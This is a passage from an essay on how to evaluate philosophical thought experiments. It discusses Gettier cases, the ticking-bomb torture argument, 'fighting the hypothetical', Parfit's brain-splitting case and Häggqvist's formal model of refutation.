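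| Gettier's Smith | The definition of knowledge | Practice at judging who knows what | Agreement among speakers, and what the concept is for | Most philosophers accept it, and surveys mostly support it |
| Runaway trolley | Principles about killing and saving | Conflicting intuitions about harm and numbers | Changing the order and the details | The footbridge verdict is fairly steady, the switch verdict less so |
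| Consenting siblings | Whether the act is wrong | Aversion, taboo and doubts about the story | How often such feelings mislead | Unsettled, since nobody knows how often they do |
| Parfit's vast population | Which population is better | Reactions to huge numbers and drab lives | Other principles, and known biases | Unsettled, since every known theory has some repellent result |
| Chinese room | Whether a program is enough for understanding | What the man in the room would report | Changing details of the story | Convincing about the man, but not about the whole system |

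In three of these cases, a reader can accept everything the story describes and still reject the conclusion. Tying two stones together doesn't make them fall much faster, the two particles behave as quantum theory predicts, and the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. The doubtful step is the inference from the stones to a law for all materials, from the particles to the incompleteness of quantum theory, or from the man to a claim about the whole system.

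Verdicts have held up better where people have long experience of similar situations and would have noticed their mistakes, as with knots and knowledge. But the experience has to be of the right kind. People misjudge the rod because they have spent their lives among slow-moving things.

Galileo's and Gettier's clearest successes are both refutations, and one good case is enough to refute a general claim. Establishing a general law also requires a reason to think it has no exceptions.

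### Good reasons

In *Thin, Fine and with Sensitivity*, Andow imagines that an evil demon causes 5 per cent of our intuitions, while the other 95 per cent are highly reliable. If we can't tell which ones come from the demon, learning that it exists should make us slightly less confident in all our intuitions, but it doesn't help us avoid the bad ones. Similarly, a general warning that thought experiments can mislead doesn't help us identify the ones that do. A critic needs to find a fault in the particular thought experiment that better ones lack. There are seven main faults to look for.

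1. The scenario is incoherent, or it leaves out a detail that the verdict needs. Could someone fill in the whole situation without contradiction, and would any way of doing so change the verdict? Gettier has to rule out, for example, that Smith has inside information about the coins.
2. A hidden premise is false. What else must be true, besides what the author stipulates, for the conclusion to follow? The rod and slot argument assumes that things parallel for one observer are parallel for all.
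3. The verdict changes with irrelevant details. Would people give the same verdict if they read the cases in another order or in other words? Many judge turning the trolley more harshly just after reading about the footbridge.
4. The verdict has a cause unconnected with its truth. Would people reach it whether or not it was true? Singer and Greene think they would in the case of the siblings.
5. An equally good rival scenario gives the opposite verdict. Does either side have better evidence for its version? Nobody has observed two spheres in an otherwise empty universe, so Newton's verdict about the cord is easy to oppose.
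6. The conclusion claims more than the verdict supports. What is the most that would follow if the verdict were correct? The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't establish that the whole system is ignorant of it.
7. The verdict does not carry over to real conditions. What would someone who acted on the conclusion have to know, and could they know it? The ticking bomb argument for torture fails on this point.

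A thought experiment with one of these faults may still have a true conclusion, and its author can sometimes repair it by adding a sentence.

Cooper explains how careful people miss incoherent scenarios and false premises. On her account, thought experimenters answer a series of "what if" questions and try to fit the answers into a consistent model. They may answer a question wrongly, either because they don't know the laws that govern what they are imagining or because those laws don't hold in the imagined situation. They may also misjudge whether their answers are consistent. For example, Escher's drawings look like pictures of buildings, but nobody could build what they show. Lucretius made the opposite mistake when he saw a contradiction in a finite space without an edge.

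Cooper thinks people are less likely to answer a "what if" question wrongly in physics, where they can state the relevant laws and check whether they apply. Someone who imagines strange things happening to people has to extend a vague concept by analogy, and the way the author tells the story strongly affects which analogy comes to mind. She advises keeping the imagined situation as simple as possible to avoid mistakes about whether it is consistent.

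In *Fanciful Examples*, Stoner and Swartwood (2017) propose three tests for any case that a philosopher uses to change someone's moral beliefs. Most readers must be able to reach a definite verdict, they must still accept it after some reflection, and the verdict must really conflict with the belief being challenged.

Stoner and Swartwood's example of a story without a definite verdict comes from Parfit. You and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage. You could save your child by using a woman called Black as a shield, without her consent, and she would lose a leg. You could save yourself in the same way, and she would lose her other leg. You think that only saving a child could justify such an injury, so you save your child and let yourself die. Parfit expected readers to judge that you act wrongly but don't treat Black merely as a means. Stoner and Swartwood can't tell whether you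 act wrongly. The story has too many interacting parts, and it leaves out Black's reasons for refusing, which might matter.

A verdict can also be definite but suspect. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a woman who takes a drug to increase her sexual pleasure, knowing that it will probably cause any child she conceives to be disabled. He expected readers to condemn her, and used that verdict against some claims made by disability activists. Elizabeth Barnes replied that the story appeals to dubious attitudes towards mothers, women's pleasure and disabled children. Stoner and Swartwood agree that readers should put little trust in their verdict, since it is hard to separate from those attitudes. McMahan therefore needs another argument, though the woman may still be acting wrongly.

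Arguments from pairs of cases often draw conclusions that claim too much. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who will each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Most readers think that Jones behaves as badly as Smith. Rachels inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and used this to argue against the American Medical Association's rule that doctors may sometimes let patients die but may never kill them.

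Shelly Kagan objected in 1988 that a difference may matter in some cases without mattering in all. A pair of cases from Philippa Foot supports him. A rescue worker is driving to save five people from the tide. In one version, she drives past a man who will die without her help. In the other, the man is trapped in the road and she runs him over. Killing him seems clearly worse than leaving him. The Smith and Jones cases therefore refute only the claim that killing is *always* worse than letting die. Stoner and Swartwood point out that supporters of the doctors' rule need only hold that the difference matters when doctors treat dying patients.

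### The ticking bomb

Social scientists say an experiment has internal validity if the factor they varied caused the result, and external validity if the result also holds outside the laboratory. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, applies these terms to imaginary cases. He describes an experiment in which changing the colour of a candidate's hair in a photograph slightly affects how many people say they would vote for that candidate. The finding could be sound without applying to elections, where voters know much more about the candidates. Similarly, a correct verdict about an imaginary case can be of no use outside that case.

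This has mattered a great deal in debates about torture. In one thought experiment, a captured terrorist knows the location of a bomb that will soon kill thousands of people, and he will reveal it only under torture. Many people judge that torturing him would be permissible. Hall (2022), in *Torture and Ticking Bombs*, says that the political philosopher Michael Walzer famously used such a case, in which a newly elected politician must decide whether to authorise the torture of a rebel leader.

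The example was already well known before the attacks of September 2001, according to *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* (2010). The legal scholar Charles Black had written about an atom bomb "ticking somewhere in the city", and the judge Richard Posner later imagined a terrorist with a suitcase full of smallpox sprays. Some people use the story to defend real torture.

1. In the ticking bomb scenario, torture is permissible.
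2. Therefore torture is not always wrong.
3. Therefore governments may torture suspected terrorists when many lives are at risk.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. The story simply stipulates several things that a real interrogator would have to find out or guess:

- There is a bomb, and it will go off too soon for slower methods but late enough for torture to work.
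- The prisoner is the right person and knows where the bomb is.
- He will talk under torture before time runs out.
- What he says will be true.
- Nothing else would work, such as ordinary questioning, a search or an evacuation.
- Someone can reach the bomb and disarm it.
- The torture will stop with this prisoner.

Suppose that an interrogator is 80 per cent sure of each of the first six, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then

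0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about one in four. In the other three cases out of four, the torture is useless or unnecessary. Real interrogators would often have less to go on. Stoner and Swartwood cite Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, when they set out the objection that few real plots involve a ticking bomb, that suspects are hard to identify, and that torture doesn't produce reliable testimony. Other opponents of torture add that they know of no verified case that comes close to the story.

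*On Thought Experiments*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argues that the story mixes a moral question with factual ones, such as how often people tell the truth under torture, which a reader can't answer by imagining the scene, however carefully she does it. The post also suggests that readers may be answering as the hero of an action film would. Its rule that a good thought experiment is never about an observable fact is too strict, since Stevin's chain is about one. But Stevin could draw on everyone's experience of chains, while most readers have no experience of interrogations.

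The philosopher Henry Shue, whom Stoner and Swartwood quote, describes two ways such stories mislead. Idealization adds good features that reality lacks, such as certainty about the prisoner's guilt. Abstraction leaves out bad features of reality, such as the institutions that would have to train torturers.

Physicists also idealise, but they can often correct for it. Dowding's example is the law of the lever, which assumes a rigid beam and no friction. An engineer can estimate how far a real lever will depart from the law, and the difference is often too small to matter. Nobody has a similar way to work out how a verdict about a known bomber should change when the interrogator has only a suspect.

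A defender of torture might answer that even a small chance of saving thousands of lives outweighs one prisoner's pain, but the original story doesn't support this new verdict. Someone who accepts torture for a 1 per cent chance of success must expect to torture about a hundred people for every success, including some who know nothing. Many readers who would torture a known bomber would refuse to do that.

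The story does threaten the claim that torture is wrong in every possible situation. Stoner and Swartwood compare it to the novel *Les Misérables*, in which Jean Valjean steals bread to feed hungry children. If he was right to do it, theft isn't always wrong, but it doesn't follow that theft should be legal. Someone can therefore accept the ticking bomb verdict and still think that torture is almost certain to be wrong in practice. (An opponent of all torture can also reject the verdict, but then she has to explain why so many people share it.)

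Spino's *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012) likewise argues that the scenario is not a counterexample to policies against torture, but that imaginary cases still have a place in ethics. Shue wrote in the 1970s that "artificial cases make bad ethics". In 2005 he replaced this with narrower advice, "do not base any institutional preparations on imaginary cases", which fits the problem much better.

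Some critics object to telling the story at all. Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, argues that it turns a moral choice into a brain-teaser and so weakens people's sense that some acts are unthinkable. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario* (2007) warns that it can lead well-intentioned societies towards legal and systematic torture. These are good reasons to be careful about where and how one uses the story, but they don't affect whether the verdict about it is correct. Anyone who wants to know whether an act is wrong without exception has to consider extreme cases.

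### Bad reasons

A thought experiment can be unrealistic and still be useful, though the ticking bomb has encouraged the idea that it can't. Stoner and Swartwood imagine a seven-legged alien with a snout that lands on earth and asks the way to a library. Nearly everyone will say it would be wrong to kill and eat the alien to find out how it tastes, and that verdict is a problem for anyone who thinks only human beings matter morally. The story is absurd, but the reader knows everything she needs to reach a verdict. Cooper makes a similar point about Einstein's idea of running alongside a beam of light. A real runner would be exhausted and his shoes would burn up long before he reached that speed, but neither problem has anything to do with light.

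When a strange thought experiment fails, the reason may be that it asks readers to take up a point of view they can hardly adopt, rather than that it is strange. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as other people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Readers were supposed to find this irrational. Stoner and Swartwood, following Sharon Street, doubt that anyone can easily imagine being such a man, who would schedule agony for Tuesday and then bitterly regret it when Tuesday came. But most Americans today would also find it hard to imagine having been born into slavery, which really happened to many people, so the difficulty in both cases comes from the point of view and not from how far-fetched the story is.

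Dowding is more suspicious of fantasy. He argues that the more fantastic a story is, the more it leaves unspecified, so readers may be reacting to details they have added themselves. In one of Thomson's stories about abortion, seeds that grow into people drift through the air, and one gets past a faulty window screen and takes root in the carpet. Readers could reach different verdicts depending on whether they imagine that what grows there is a person or only like one.

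I think Stoner and Swartwood are right that being unrealistic isn't a fault in itself, but Dowding is right to treat it as a warning sign. A lack of realism matters when the verdict depends on how the unrealistic part works. For example, to reach a verdict readers need to know what grows from Thomson's seeds, but not how the alien digests its food.

Disliking where a thought experiment leads is an even weaker reason to reject it. Alastair Norcross imagined Fred, who can enjoy chocolate only after taking an extract from the glands of tortured puppies, and so tortures puppies in his basement. Norcross compared him to people who eat factory-farmed meat. A reader's wish to go on eating meat is no evidence for or against the comparison. She can instead argue that a difference between the cases matters, such as that Fred does the torturing himself, or decide that Fred does nothing wrong.

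An *implausible* conclusion, unlike a merely unwelcome one, can be evidence against an argument. Parfit's judgement about the vast population, for example, counts against the total view if it is well founded. To tell the two apart, a reader can ask whether she would still doubt the conclusion if she had nothing to lose by accepting it.

People also reject thought experiments by saying that they would find a third option, such as shouting to the workers on the track or derailing the trolley. A serious version of this complaint is that moral skill largely consists in noticing what matters in a situation and finding ways to avoid a painful choice, and an author who fixes the facts and allows only two actions makes both abilities useless. The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that some of Parfit's stories put readers in a world where "authorial fiat" restricts their natural reactions.

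Stoner and Swartwood reply that such stories are meant to reveal a conflict between a reader's general beliefs and her verdict on a case, not to train or display moral skill. A reader who believes that one should always save the most lives, but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge, has discovered such a conflict. She can't remove it by imagining another way to save the people on the track, such as shouting a warning. However, looking for a third option is a good response when someone uses the ticking bomb to defend a policy, because a real official would have other options and ought to try them.

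### Fighting the hypothetical

On the forum LessWrong and elsewhere, people call it "fighting the hypothetical" when someone disputes the details of a scenario to avoid answering the question. Suppose a philosopher asks whether a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Someone answers that the patients' bodies might reject the organs, or that people would stop going to hospital if they heard about it. Both may be true, but the philosopher still doesn't know whether this person thinks the killing would be wrong if neither problem arose.

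As a remedy, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested in 2009 that we consider the least convenient possible world, a version of the story without any of the facts that would let you avoid the difficult question. For example, the visitor is a perfect match for all five patients, and nobody will ever find out. If you still think the killing is wrong, you have some other reason, and can now try to say what it is. If you change your mind, your original objection was only practical.

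Some philosophers distrust hypothetical questions altogether, an attitude sometimes called "hypophobia". Donald Davidson, for example, distrusted thought experiments that claim to reveal what we would say in conditions that never arise. Häggqvist (2009), in *A Model for Thought Experiments*, replies that this misdescribes the stories Davidson had in mind, which include Putnam's Twin Earth. Putnam asked what we, as we are now, should say about the people who live there, not what we would say if we lived there ourselves.

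The advice to consider the least convenient world can pressure people into dropping reasons they still believe, as happened when Royzman's interviewer insisted that the siblings came to no harm. And once an author has removed everything that usually makes an act wrong, the verdict may reveal little about ordinary cases. The advice works best for finding out what someone thinks in principle.

It is also sometimes legitimate to question a stipulation, most clearly when it conflicts with something else in the story. A man who works through rules by hand can't also give answers at the speed of normal conversation, so a critic of the Chinese room may ask which of the two to imagine. A reader may also need to know what a stipulation means. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more happiness from everything than anyone else does that utilitarianism seems to require giving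 it everything. Dowding points out that a utilitarian who doubts that we can compare people's happiness so precisely may also doubt that such a monster could exist.

A reader also doesn't have to accept a stipulation that already contains the answer. If Gettier had stipulated that Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, he would have given readers no reason to believe it. A reader who can't believe a stipulation should admit it, because her verdict may be about a different story. Royzman's students did so when they said that the siblings' relationship was bound to suffer.

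Finally, a reader can accept a stipulation when judging the case and question it when someone applies the conclusion to real life. This is the right way to treat the ticking bomb case. A reader who refuses to say whether torture would be permissible if it were certain to work is fighting the hypothetical, but it is fair to ask a government that proposes to torture someone how it knows that torture will work.

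### People who divide like amoebas

Stipulations are hardest to assess when the scenario could never happen. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined that his body is dying, and so are the brains of his two identical brothers. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Both men who wake up think they are Parfit, seem to remember his life and have his character.

1. Parfit would survive if only one half of his brain were successfully transplanted.
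2. When both transplants succeed, each man is related to him in the way that would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed.
3. Parfit can't be both men, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other.
4. Therefore he is neither of them.
5. But a double success can't be as bad for him as death.
6. Therefore what matters in survival is not being the same person.

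This would be an important result, since most people assume that wanting to survive means wanting to still exist themselves.

Wilkes thought that nobody could learn anything from such stories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, besides complaining about missing background, she argued that human beings are a natural kind, a group like gold or tigers whose members share laws that science can discover, and that these laws are interconnected. A full account of human perception, for instance, would have to connect with an account of language, because people usually see things *as* something they can describe. So nobody can imagine one law changed and assume that the rest will stay the same. Wilkes held that the laws that make us human, taken together, rule out our dividing.

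Wilkes added that persons, unlike human beings, are not a natural kind. A physicist who imagines a world without friction can use physics to work out which other details matter. Wilkes thought there might be no answer, even in principle, to the question of which details matter to being the same person.

Cooper accepts part of this. She says a thought experiment differs from a daydream because the thinker follows the consequences through. If you imagine extending university holidays, you also have to imagine shorter courses or longer degrees, and more money for each student. She tries to do the same for a story she takes from Bernard Williams, in which people split like amoebas. She asks whether they split down the middle, with an arm and a leg each, in which case they would fall over and their organs would fall out, or whether they first grow an extra head and extra limbs. She concludes that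 the story fails because we can't answer such questions.

But Cooper doesn't think impossible scenarios are always useless. Physicists use computers to study universes in which gravity has a different strength. Someone who understands the relevant laws can do the same in her head, at least in simple cases, so a critic who trusts the computer but not the person has to explain why. Like the example of the inverse cube law, this is a good defence of thought experiments about impossible physics, but not of those about people who split like amoebas.

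The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests adding more of the relevant details, and Parfit's use of surgery does this fairly well. People have survived the loss of half the brain, and the case doesn't require anyone to grow a second head. No surgeon could come close to performing the transplants, and each half might not support a complete mental life, but the argument requires only that the two men are as closely connected to the original man as someone who survives with half a brain is to his earlier self.

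Wilkes's objection is stronger against stories in which everybody divides regularly than against a single operation in a world otherwise like ours. If everybody divided, would a promise bind both of the people who came from the one who made it? Who would own the house, or go to prison? People who lived like that might not have our concept of a person, and we can't consult their practices. A single operation raises some of the same questions, but leaves our concept and most of our practices in place. I therefore think Parfit's argument survives her objection about background, though its fifth premise is still a verdict about something nobody has experienced.

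Jonathan Dancy's doubts about imaginary cases in ethics would apply even to perfectly realistic ones. His 1985 paper *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* asks whether a verdict on an imagined case is supposed to establish that some feature counts in favour of an act, though other features could outweigh it, or to establish what someone ought to do all things considered. Dancy also asks why a real case that shares every feature we relied on must get the same verdict, however much it differs in other ways. He calls it "hopeless" to extract principles from imaginary cases and apply them to real ones.

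Dancy is a particularist. He thinks that morality has few true general principles, if any, and that a feature can matter in one case and not in another. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* explains that, on his view, imagined cases can still serve as reminders. Someone who has considered many of them has a kind of checklist of what might matter in the next real decision. The paper argues that the philosopher John Dewey's account of imagination explains how people learn from such cases better than Dancy's own account does.

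The examples of Smith, Jones and the rescue worker support Dancy's worry, since the difference between killing and letting die seems to matter in one pair of cases but not in the other. But his worry is much less serious when a thought experiment is used to refute a general claim. The violinist case can refute the claim that it is always wrong to let someone die whom you could save, even if our judgment about it doesn't apply to any other case. Only the further conclusion about pregnancy depends on whether pregnancy is like the violinist case.

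People can examine the differences between a thought experiment and a real case one at a time. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if you ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, you also ought to help people who are starving far away. He then considered whether distance matters, and whether it matters that many others could help. Dowding mentions another difference. If a child were drowning in the pond every day, it might be better to get people to build a fence than to keep wading in, which suggests working for political change as well as giving aid. The story starts the argument, but most of the argument consists of comparing the story with the real case.

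### Häggqvist's model

In *Thought Experiments, Formalization, and Disagreement*, the philosopher Sören Häggqvist (2017) tries to describe the form of a thought experiment meant to refute a theory. In his description, T is the theory under test, C is the scenario, and P is something that would be true in the scenario if the theory were correct.

1. C is possible.
2. If C were the case, P would be false.
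3. If T is true, then P would be true if C were the case.
4. Therefore T is false.

In one of his examples, Smith looks at a clock at 8:28 and comes to believe that it is 8:28, but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Here T is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, C is the story about Smith, and P is the claim that he knows the time. The story seems possible and Smith seems not to know the time, but the theory implies that he does.

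The argument is valid because P can't be both true and false in the same possible situation. The argument needs premise 1 because, on the usual account, any claim about what would happen in an impossible situation counts as true. If C were impossible, premise 2 and the theory's prediction could both be true, so they wouldn't conflict.

The model also distinguishes three ways to reject a thought experiment: a critic can say that the scenario is impossible, that the verdict is wrong, or that the case is irrelevant to the theory. Häggqvist uses the Chinese room to illustrate the first two. Some critics say that nothing could work as Searle describes at the speed he needs, while others say that the system would understand Chinese. The same critic may switch between these objections, but they require different answers.

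A critic who calls a case irrelevant accepts both the scenario and the verdict but rejects premise 3. This makes sense when a theory was never meant to cover every possible situation. A defender of a moral principle meant for human life might agree that the principle gives the wrong answer for people who grow from seeds, but deny that this matters. Häggqvist mentions R. M. Hare's defence of utilitarianism as roughly this kind of reply. The reply can easily become an excuse, so a defender ought to be able to say which situations the theory covers without first checking where it fails.

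Häggqvist thinks that philosophers who study the form of thought experiments have paid too much attention to Gettier. Hardly any of them dispute that his stories are possible or that Smith lacks knowledge, but they dispute most other famous cases at length.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that none of the commonly accepted philosophical thought experiments satisfies Häggqvist's model. If so, either the accepted examples are much worse than philosophers believe or the model is too strict. But the encyclopedia doesn't specify which examples fail or why, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Häggqvist's treatment of the stopped clock. He fits that story to his model and calls the resulting argument valid, and its premises are about as widely accepted as any in philosophy.

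The claim might still be true on a stricter reading. Häggqvist wrote in 2009 that the issue is whether people are *justified* in accepting the premises, and that with thought experiments even what counts as relevant is open to dispute. If the model requires a justification that answers every such doubt, perhaps no philosophical example satisfies it. But few laboratory experiments would satisfy it either, since a critic can always question the equipment or the background assumptions.

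Häggqvist doesn't use the model to certify thought experiments. He compares it to the formal schemes that philosophers of science once drew up for testing hypotheses. Those schemes fitted bad experiments as well as good ones, but they helped people see where a disagreement lay. The stopped clock and the Chinese room can both take the form he describes. Hardly anyone disputes the premises about the clock, but Searle's critics have disputed both whether his room is possible and what would be true in it.
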